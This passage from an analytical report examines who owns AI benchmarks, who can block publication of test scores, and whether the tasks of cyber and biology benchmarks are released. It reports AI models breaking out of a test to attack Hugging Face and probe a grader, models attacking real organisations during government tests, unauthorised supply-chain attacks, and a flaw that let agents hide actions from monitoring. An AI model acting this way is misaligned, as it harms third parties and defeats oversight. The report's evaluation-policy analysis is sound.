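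Ownership also affected who did the testing. OpenAI had the problems and answers, so unlike its competitors, it could run the whole benchmark itself, choose the computing budget and announce a record without involving Epoch. The two later divided the work in at least one case. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI conducted and Epoch graded. This split guards against generous grading, but the developer still sets the harness and the computing budget.

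### How a holdout set works

Suppose a benchmark has 300 problems. Its keeper picks 50 at random and gives the developer the answers to the other 250. The developer's model can really solve 30% of problems of this kind, but it has also memorised the answers to 50 that it couldn't have solved. The keeper then scores the two groups separately:

Answers known to the developer: (75 solved + 50 memorised) ÷ 250 = 50%

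Answers held out: 15 solved ÷ 50 = 30%

The overall score is about 47%, which looks respectable on its own. The 20-point gap between the groups shows that the model had memorised answers, and the held-out score is a fair estimate of its real ability. The held-out questions have to be chosen at random, because otherwise a gap might only mean that one group was harder.

Epoch has done this comparison with several OpenAI models. By 2026, FrontierMath had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 48 in Tier 4, a research-level set that OpenAI commissioned later. OpenAI had all the Tier 1–3 problems and the solutions to 237 of them. It had 28 of the Tier 4 problems, with solutions, and had not received the other 20. The scores come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

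| Model | Tier | Solutions known to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch found no sign that GPT-5.2 Pro had learned the known problems, and concluded that neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring. With 53 held-out problems, the gap in Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant, so the holdout set could easily miss a smaller boost.

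The Tier 4 scores are odd in the other direction, because both models did much better on the problems OpenAI hadn't received. This may be luck, or those 20 problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from knowing the other 28. Epoch could check by scoring a Claude model on the same two groups. Anthropic has seen neither, so Claude's gap would show the difference in difficulty, and only a smaller gap for the other two models would suggest that OpenAI's access had helped.

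A holdout set also protects less when the developer has the questions. OpenAI has the text of the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them or have a stronger model try, though there is no sign that it has. Withholding the whole problem, as Epoch did for 20 problems in Tier 4, is safer, but that protection weakens with use because Epoch normally has to send the problems to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. To test GPT-5.2 Pro, it entered the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website by hand. Epoch takes the risk seriously with some companies, since it ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers "for data security".

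A holdout set also can't detect whether a developer has tuned its models to a style of problem. If OpenAI used the known problems to choose between experimental models, it might end up with one that is better at questions with short, checkable answers. Its scores on the known and held-out problems would rise together. Some of the gain would be real mathematical skill and some would be skill at FrontierMath's style of problem, and the holdout set couldn't separate them.

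### FrontierMath in 2026

Holdout sets don't fix faulty questions, and FrontierMath had many. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A month later it released version 2, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, changes that affected 42% of the original 350 problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Outsiders found faults in EVMbench, whose tasks were public, within two weeks. The full clean-up of FrontierMath came 19 months after its launch, no doubt partly because so few people were allowed to see the problems.

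The corrections also happened to test for contamination. A model that had memorised a wrong answer from the old key would lose a point once Epoch fixed the key, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board. An average can hide a few losses, but this is what one would expect if the models had been working out the right answers.

OpenAI's ownership didn't keep its models in first place. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 2 at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 98% for the model of the same name, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish the strongest models.

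Epoch's disclosure has improved a great deal. The benchmark's pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch has published the exact split. On its funders page, Epoch commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The same page lists OpenAI as a client for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, which suggests that OpenAI helped pay for the corrections. Google DeepMind and xAI have also been clients. Most of Epoch's money comes from donors, especially the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also says it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which is a modest conflict of interest.

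xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied credits, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

Epoch changed the ownership terms for its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026. The benchmark consists of questions that no mathematician has answered, so there are no solutions to leak. For each question, Epoch wrote a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer works. Epoch owns the whole benchmark and will sell access to the verifiers to anyone, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Buyers can privately check their models' attempts as often as they like. That is still a useful advantage, but competitors can buy the same access.

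### The same terms for a cyber benchmark

If OpenAI's 2024 contract had been for 300 tasks like PicShrink instead of mathematics questions, OpenAI would own the tasks and hold about 250 working attacks written by outside experts. A leak of one of those attacks could do real harm, whereas a leaked mathematics solution spoils one question.

A leading developer might learn little from the collection, since its own models can already write many such attacks, and it may have better security than a university laboratory. But the attacks would sit at a company whose agents have already broken out of a test. The promise not to train on the tasks would also matter more than it does in mathematics, because breaking it could make OpenAI's models better at attacking computers as well as inflate their scores.

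The ban on sharing would be the worst term to copy into a contract for a cyber benchmark. Suppose an exploit writer discovers that the PicShrink flaw also affects the current version of the program. Under Epoch's terms, the benchmark's builder would need OpenAI's written permission to send the task or its exploit to PicShrink's maintainers, or to give the tasks to a government institute. A cyber contract would have to exempt both kinds of sharing, or the owner could delay a repair by being slow to reply.

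Withholding only the solutions would offer little protection, because the developer would still have the flawed program and the picture that crashes it, and could ask its best model to write the exploit. The benchmark's builder would have to withhold whole tasks. Contributors would also have more at stake than the mathematicians did, because an exploit writer who was told only that "an AI company" was paying would be handing over an attack tool without knowing who would own it.

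Epoch's newer approach would also be hard to apply to benchmarks of dangerous skills. Selling verifiers to anyone is fair to competing AI companies, but a company selling a grader for attacks would need to vet its buyers. A benchmark of unsolved tasks starts with no exploits to guard, but every success would give one to whoever ran the model.

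## Who decides which results are published?

Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath gave it the right to test any company's model and publish the score. When an evaluator lacks that right, several people can stop a score from being published, and at least one of them can do so before the test begins.

### Getting permission to run the test

When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 never started on an exploit. In 88.2% of cases, OpenAI's system stopped the model before it used any tools. In the others, the model explored the test machine over an average of 4.4 successful requests before it was stopped.

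Researchers without special permission would therefore have given a score of zero to a model that can solve 120 tasks. Outsiders can measure the underlying skill only with OpenAI's approval, and that skill is what matters if someone steals the model or gets around the filters.

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under two trusted access programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI has since become more careful. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. It reserves a more permissive version for a smaller group of approved security users and continues to monitor what they do.

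Approval removes only some of the obstacles. Both programmes turn off the filters around the model, but a model can also refuse because of its training, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds. OpenAI is relying more on this kind of refusal. In its own tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good for the public but makes testing harder. Turning off the filters doesn't prevent refusals that come from training, so testers need a different version of the model, which only OpenAI can supply.

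It is unclear whether the terms of either programme restrict what approved researchers may publish. They can't ban publication completely, because the ExploitGym paper appeared with results that neither company would have chosen to advertise. But OpenAI and Anthropic employees were among its authors, so the paper is weak evidence of how the companies would treat researchers who have no colleagues there. Monitoring could also let a developer see how its model performed before the researchers write up their results. A developer can presumably end a researcher's access too, and applicants it rejects have no results to publish.

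### Models that only the developer has

A developer has more control when its model is unreleased, because outsiders can't test even a restricted version. The terms on which Anthropic gave ExploitBench's builders access to Mythos Preview are not public, but what Lee and Brumley released gives some idea of their effect. They published all their code and test environments, and the transcripts for the eight public models. For Mythos Preview, they published scores and a turn-by-turn account of one successful attack.

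That attack was on a flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in all three attempts. On the 18 flaws it exploited at least once, it typically succeeded in two attempts out of three. Readers can therefore follow one of the model's most consistent successes, but none of its attempts on the 23 flaws where it never ran its own code.

There are decent reasons to withhold the remaining transcripts. They contain working attacks on a browser engine, and a competitor could learn from the model's reasoning or train on it. Lee and Brumley may have agreed with these reasons or simply accepted a condition. But the missing transcripts come from the model that produced nearly all of the paper's striking results.

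Government testers also depend on companies' permission. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute as voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

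In September 2026 that goodwill seemed less reliable. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Press reports attributed this to a White House request that both companies keep new models from British testers until a US review was finished. So a developer's own government can also prevent a score, even when the developer might be willing to allow the test.

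The US review is unlikely to fill the gap for the public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but was not releasing it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the US government measures or which results would worry it.

The British institute did regain access. In The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He acknowledged the arrangement's weakness, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

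A developer loses this control once it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute tested two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore prevent outsiders from measuring a new level of skill for perhaps half a year, until someone else's model reaches it. That is a long time in this field, and a warning about the new skill is most useful early in that period.

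### Choosing which scores to announce

A developer that tests its model in many ways can choose which results to announce. The clearest study of this problem concerns chatbots, not hacking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into a ranking that developers like to quote. The study found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released its Llama 4 models.

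This matters even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company submits 27 versions that are all equally good, and luck alone moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of 27 such scores will, on average, be about two standard deviations too high:

10 points × 2.0 ≈ 20 points

A competitor that submits one version has no such advantage, and appears to be 20 points behind a company whose model is no better.

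LMArena disputed the study and rejected some of its figures. It said that it had publicly described its private testing since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public couldn't use. The last point is reasonable, and if LMArena collects new votes after a release, the effect of luck should fade. But this doesn't help much when a score includes votes from the private phase. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit the number of private versions and stop developers from withdrawing scores.

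When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a high LMArena ranking for a version it had tuned for conversation, but it released a different version. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer.

Singh and colleagues could count the 27 versions because the private tests took place on a public website. When a developer runs an exploit benchmark on its own servers, outsiders cannot count the versions it tested.

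GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer's announcement can differ from an outside test. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported that OpenAI released the model with a perfect score on ExploitBench and praised it for "respecting task boundaries". On 28 September the AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) without permission, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

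Both could be true, since the tests were different and a model can be more careful in general but worse in one kind of situation. Readers could compare the two only because the institute had its own website and was willing to publish. OpenAI's release documents are not just advertising, though. In November the company rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", a label that a developer worried only about its image would have tried to avoid.

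### What outside testers may publish

The institute's largest test of OpenAI's models so far, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier simulations included a weak route that the institute had planted for models to find. Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover its own way to the administrator's password data.

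According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the institute had not expected any public model to pass the test in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

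The AI Security Institute was open about the weaknesses of its work. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it said it had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the public versions perform. It also disclosed that a misconfigured router had let the models reach internal systems it had meant to protect, and that no security team was watching the network. The Jakarta Post quoted its view that the findings were "a floor, not a ceiling". These disclosures are good signs of independence, because neither OpenAI's marketing staff nor the institute's own would have asked for all of them.

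Diario TI reported that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its system card, the document describing a model's tests and risks, on 17 November. The institute's report came out on 1 December. For two weeks, the public could read OpenAI's assessment of the model but not the government's. The institute may have needed the time to write its report. It isn't public whether OpenAI could review the report, ask for changes or delay it.

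Zero Energy also doesn't show what happens when the institute and OpenAI disagree, since the institute said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The September finding about supply-chain attacks is better evidence of that. The institute published it even though OpenAI contributes money to one of the institute's grant programmes.

Private testers have published unwelcome results too. Irregular, which sells its services to OpenAI, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its individual challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. The two were about level at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Irregular's contract with OpenAI is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it had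 a right to publish these results or needed permission.

The terms are clearer for a newer arrangement, in which a developer lets outside researchers work inside the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported the conditions. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed.

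If the tester isn't free to discuss redactions, readers may not be able to tell a complete report from one that has been cut. If they can see a black bar over two paragraphs of a PicShrink report, they know that something is missing and can ask the tester whether it changes the conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

Later arrangements seem better. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI wrote in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*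 that the groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but that it can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Test | Developer | What the developer can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | OpenAI | Cannot stop Epoch from publishing scores |
| ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) | Anthropic | Not public |
| Zero Energy (AI Security Institute) | OpenAI | Not public |
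| Astra assessment (Irregular) | OpenAI | Not public |
| Monitoring pilot (METR and Redwood) | OpenAI | Redact a broad summary, with no independent disclosure of the redactions |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| Four embedded groups | OpenAI | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Researchers who study a company from the inside have the clearest publication terms, which is a little odd because the tests that produce the most quoted hacking scores have the least public terms. The embedded groups look at safeguards and working practices more than at benchmark scores, so their terms don't automatically apply to benchmarks. Some of the wording is also vague. A "request" for a delay could mean that the group is free to refuse, or that refusing would lose it the next contract.

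### The investigation of the July 2026 incident

After OpenAI's models broke out of the ExploitGym test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the company had to decide how much of its own failure outsiders could examine.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's staff had already said that the activity leading up to the incident began in May. For most of that period, and for the days when OpenAI was working out that its own models were responsible, the public has only OpenAI's account and whatever the victims recorded.

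OpenAI also supplied the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, a kind of material that developers rarely share. METR and Redwood's 91-page report covers one week, and OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole affair. METR and Redwood reached their own conclusion that the models were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, rather than looking for the benchmark's answers as many journalists had assumed. It isn't clear from press coverage whether OpenAI had the right to redact their report, or who chose to publish both reports on the same day, 26 August.

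METR called the arrangement "an excellent precedent". Forlini was more critical of OpenAI's own report, which omitted the instructions its researchers had given the models. OpenAI did not reply when Forlini asked about this. Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's report of 29 July, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. It needed nobody's permission, because the records were on its own computers. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. If the models had done something equally alarming within OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI would have held all the evidence and could have decided whether and when to disclose it.

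OpenAI's report did concede that some early signals could have led the company to respond sooner. In September, OpenAI announced a new framework for publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models and described six incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* noted that OpenAI admitted publishing such reports less often than it wanted to. The framework should speed up reporting, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident.

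### New conditions for outside cyber tests

That summer, the AI Security Institute found that some models had acted against real people and organisations outside a test comparing two simulated networks, which used seven models and 122 runs. It counted 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving Anthropic's models. The institute noticed the problem on 28 July, stopped the tests and told OpenAI on 3 August. The next day it published an account and admitted that it had given the models internet access without explaining how they could use it.

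A tester that reports its own mistake within a week is more believable when it reports somebody else's. It also gives developers a reason to ask for more control over outside tests. On the same day, 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to such tests. It planned to look at:

- how it identifies the riskier tests and agrees on their scope
- how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards
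- what it expects of testers on isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop
- how testers should notify it of incidents.

These measures are sensible and were needed after that July, but each one also gives the developer more influence over what outsiders can measure. An evaluator who wants internet access, because a real attacker would have it, now has to persuade the company whose model is being tested. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of independent evaluation, and promised to bring in national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on common standards. One developer would find it harder to shape standards agreed by several companies and governments to its own advantage than to do the same with a private contract.

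The institute was also revising its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), and on 1 October it published an update on the security of its testing systems. It had deliberately switched on internet access in July, but the models had none when it ran Zero Energy in November. Thesis9 doesn't link the two, and the network may have suited an offline test anyway. The models lacked tools and information that a real attacker could download, so their scores probably understate what they could do.

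### Reasons to hold a result back

Some findings are dangerous to publish immediately. In their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood discovered a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The pilot ended on 11 August, and the public learned of the weakness on 22 October, by which time OpenAI had told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards. That ten-week delay seems reasonable. Similarly, in July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a computer the agent was using, and OpenAI described the work in September. However, METR and Redwood had not checked OpenAI's fixes, so the public has to rely on the company's claim that the danger has passed.

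Review can also catch mistakes. A developer knows its model better than anyone and may notice that a grader is rejecting correct answers. The institute's own checks missed the router fault in Zero Energy, and a second reader might have spotted it. But a developer could help correct such errors without a veto, by commenting on a draft and publishing its objections next to the result.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. CNA reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which is a fair concern when the evaluators can read internal code. A benchmark score reveals much less, but it could still show that an unreleased model exists and how strong it is, which would be valuable to competitors and investors. As a compromise, the tester could wait until the model is released to publish the score, but then outsiders would get no warning while the developer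 is still deciding whether to release it. The tester could tell a government in the meantime, but only if its contract allows that.

There are good reasons to remove a working exploit from a report, or to delay publication until someone has fixed a flaw. It is much harder to justify withholding the score of a model that is already on sale. An attacker who learns that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 knows which model to try, but gets no other help in attacking a network.

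There is no documented case of a developer blocking an outside score on a dual-use benchmark, and evaluators have published results unfavorable to developers. The institute reported Astra's supply-chain attacks, and in October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the July tests. Irregular called a paying customer's model a meaningful risk. Wang and colleagues published results that embarrassed each of the companies whose staff had helped them.

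This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the record includes only the results that were published. Suppression would usually be less direct than destroying a finished report. A developer could turn down an application or drop a troublesome tester, and a tester who feared that might soften a conclusion without being asked. The people involved would have little reason to go public, and some might have signed agreements that prevented it. Irregular didn't name the models in its first FrontierCyber results, so readers can't tell from them whether it tested a particular model.

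Outsiders have usually found out about such things by accident, or because someone complained. Mathematicians learned who owned FrontierMath after a contractor posted on a forum. The public learned from a letter published in September that Anthropic had kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. In the letter, the institute recorded Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the US had access. Without it, the missing score would have looked as though the institute had not yet run the test.

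## Should the tasks and answers themselves be public?

The builders of a benchmark can release or withhold the task environments, the reference answers, the exploits that models wrote during testing, and the scores. The scores give an attacker little help, but the other three are more useful.

In the PicShrink example, an attacker would most want the working exploits, and some of the models' exploits might be better than the expert's. But even the environment alone would save them a lot of work, because it includes an old version of the software that still runs and a program that checks whether an attack succeeded. Unfortunately, an outsider who wants to check the score needs the same material.

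### What the builders released

The five security benchmarks below all have published scores, but their builders made different choices about everything else.

| Benchmark | Task environments | Reference answers | What the models wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | Public | Public | Not part of the announced release |
| ExploitGym | Patched flaws only, in use at four or more AI companies | None for some tasks | Withheld for new flaws until a fix exists or 90 days pass |
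| ExploitBench | Public | Patches but no exploits | Public for eight models, not for Mythos Preview |
| SCONE-bench | Public | Already public elsewhere | One transcript and two new exploits published |
| CWE-bench | 100 public, 150 withheld | Public for the 100 | Public for the 100 |

OpenAI released EVMbench's tasks, tools and evaluation framework, and said the vulnerabilities were historical and publicly documented. This description fits the Code4rena tasks better than the Tempo tasks, which Paradigm said came from unreleased contracts.

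Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym from flaws in public databases that already had patches, and they argue that the dataset therefore poses no immediate risk. This is mostly right, but a patch protects only the people who install it. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw against the version in use, even if the flaw is already public. Lee and Brumley report that all 41 flaws in ExploitBench carry that bounty, so an exploit for a known flaw evidently still has value.

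Building a benchmark can also add to what attackers know. Some of ExploitGym's flaws came from a database that didn't include inputs to trigger them, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the inputs and then checked each one by hand. For kernel flaws from a Google contest, they instead cut complete exploits down to small triggers and removed attack details from the descriptions. That protects the test more than the public, since the original exploits are still available from the contest.

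If a model finds a new flaw during a test, Wang and colleagues promise to withhold the material until there is a patch or the standard 90 days have passed. Security researchers use this deadline to stop software makers from ignoring reports. Ninety days may be too short for a volunteer maintainer who already receives more reports than anyone could fix, and the material could then come out before there is a patch. The problem could well come up, because a few of the models that gave up on the intended flaw looked for others by feeding the program large numbers of random inputs.

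Wang and colleagues described one successful attack, GPT-5.4's exploit of a V8 flaw, in eight steps. The exploit stopped working once they switched the mitigations back on, so the description would help students much more than criminals.

Each container that Lee and Brumley released for ExploitBench includes the patch but no exploit. They also specified the exact version of every component, so people should be able to rebuild the same test years from now. They published transcripts from eight models, which together produced only one complete exploit, so the transcripts contained little that needed to be kept secret.

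### SCONE-bench

Most of the answers to SCONE-bench, Anthropic's smart contract benchmark, are already public. Xiao, Killian and colleagues described the benchmark in late 2025, having built it in a project with MATS, a research training programme, and the Anthropic Fellows Program. It has 405 contracts that attackers robbed on three blockchains between 2020 and 2025. The contracts come from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of scripts that anyone can run to reproduce past thefts.

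For each contract, the test software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. The model gets the contract's source code, a command line, a file editor, a million coins of the blockchain's own currency and 60 minutes. It succeeds if its attack gains at least 0.1 coins. The researchers convert the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

They preferred dollars to a success rate because attackers care about money, and because two models can exploit the same flaw with very different results. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by draining every pool of money that the flaw affected. The measure's weakness is that a few rich targets dominate it. Among the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, two accounted for 92% of the value that models stole.

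Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%), for a simulated $550 million. The answers had been on the internet for years, so the models might have seen them in training. But the three best models together exploited 19 of the 34 newer contracts (56%), which is no worse. Either memory didn't help much or the newer contracts were easier.

Cheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 on an updated version with 12 thefts that took place after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, compared with $20 million for the next-best model. It was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, including one that no other model could exploit in eight attempts. The chart of these results covers only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5.

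Xiao and colleagues published the task set with their original description and promised the full harness "in the coming weeks". They acknowledged the dual-use concern but argued that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools, so defenders should have them too, in time to test and fix their contracts. Cheng and colleagues released the harness and the dataset together in May, about half a year after the promise, and gave no reason for the wait. The delay could have been due to caution or slow engineering.

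The argument for release seems sound for the task set, because DefiHackLabs had published the thefts first. The harness is a harder case because it also works on contracts that nobody has robbed yet. Xiao and colleagues showed this themselves by running two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found the same number of new vulnerabilities, two, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476:

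$3,694 − $3,476 = $218 profit, or $109 per exploit

A profit of $218 is too small to motivate a crime, but the researchers also found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole search fell as much, it would be about $1,040 and the profit about $2,650. However, a harness with two tools and a copy of a blockchain isn't hard to build, so withholding it would delay a capable attacker only briefly. Meanwhile, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview itself, which would have been much harder for an attacker to replace.

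The two new flaws also show that waiting for a patch doesn't always work. In one contract, the developers had accidentally let anyone credit themselves with extra tokens by using a calculator function. The researchers wrote to the developers and got no answer. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a security group, an anonymous outsider recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers couldn't find a way to contact the developer of the other contract. Four days after the model found the flaw in that contract, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

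Xiao and colleagues published the exploit code for both. A 90-day wait does little good when the developer is anonymous or doesn't reply. For smart contracts, it makes more sense to check whether the contract still holds money.

### Why biology is more secretive

An exploit gradually becomes useless after a software company fixes the flaw, but nobody can patch the human body against a virus in the same way, so advice on growing one stays dangerous. Biology benchmarks are therefore more private than cybersecurity ones, though their builders publish plenty of scores.

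The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Its questions ask how to carry out laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model earns a point only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. A random guess would be right once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so a leaked question is of little use without its answer.

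According to its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio published a paper on VCT but also built non-public tests, including World Class Bio, which covers very rare expert knowledge. A developer can run at least some of SecureBio's questions itself. Beam's developer ran the 107 VCT questions that need no image and 100 questions about pathogens that experts had chosen because someone might use them as weapons.

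The scores are far more open than the tasks and answers. SecureBio puts all its results on a public dashboard, which covers models from nine AI companies over more than three years and shows the leading models ahead of human experts. It has also published results for a model that its developer had not yet released. That model scored higher on VCT than any other SecureBio had tested. On two other tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions. SecureBio therefore also compared scores on only the questions each model had answered, so that refusals would not be mistaken for ignorance.

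WMDP, a 2024 set of over 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats, made its questions public after filtering out sensitive information. The remaining questions test knowledge close to the dangerous kind (the P stands for "proxy"). WMDP also used them to test methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Because the questions are public, any laboratory can repeat that work, but a high score shows only that a model knows things that people who could build a weapon would probably also know.

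AI companies help pay for some of the biology work. SecureBio's grant from the AI Safety Fund, for example, is partly company money. But the danger of publishing the answers explains the biologists' secrecy better than their sponsors' interests do. A list of expert answers to questions about pathogens would be a small manual, even if each answer were harmless on its own.

### What outsiders do with public tasks

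The best evidence that openness helps people find errors is OpenZeppelin's audit of EVMbench, which disputed four of the benchmark's listed vulnerabilities. To challenge the supposed reentrancy flaw, the auditors examined the accompanying attack code and found that the attack relied on an out-of-date balance. They could not have done that with only the contract and the scores, so a benchmark builder who publishes the tasks but hides the answers loses much of the benefit of openness.

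OpenZeppelin recommended that benchmarks include attack code that people can rerun, and that builders set up a process for disputing findings. Both are good ideas that require some openness. OpenZeppelin also recommended testing models on undisclosed flaws to avoid contamination. This is harder to combine with openness, because a builder can't responsibly publish a flaw until someone fixes it, and once the flaw is public, it is no longer undisclosed.

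Public tasks also let people test models that the builder left out, as Peng and colleagues did with EVMbench. A competitor can run its own model on SCONE-bench and see whether it scores above $35 million. Defenders can also use SCONE-bench's harness to check a contract before its owner puts it on a blockchain, while the owner can still change the code.

Publishing the tasks and answers risks contamination, which happens when models train on them. OpenAI put a canary string in EVMbench, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the files and leave them out of training data. But OpenZeppelin pointed out that the original audit reports were already online without one. A canary string also works only if whoever collects the data is honest.

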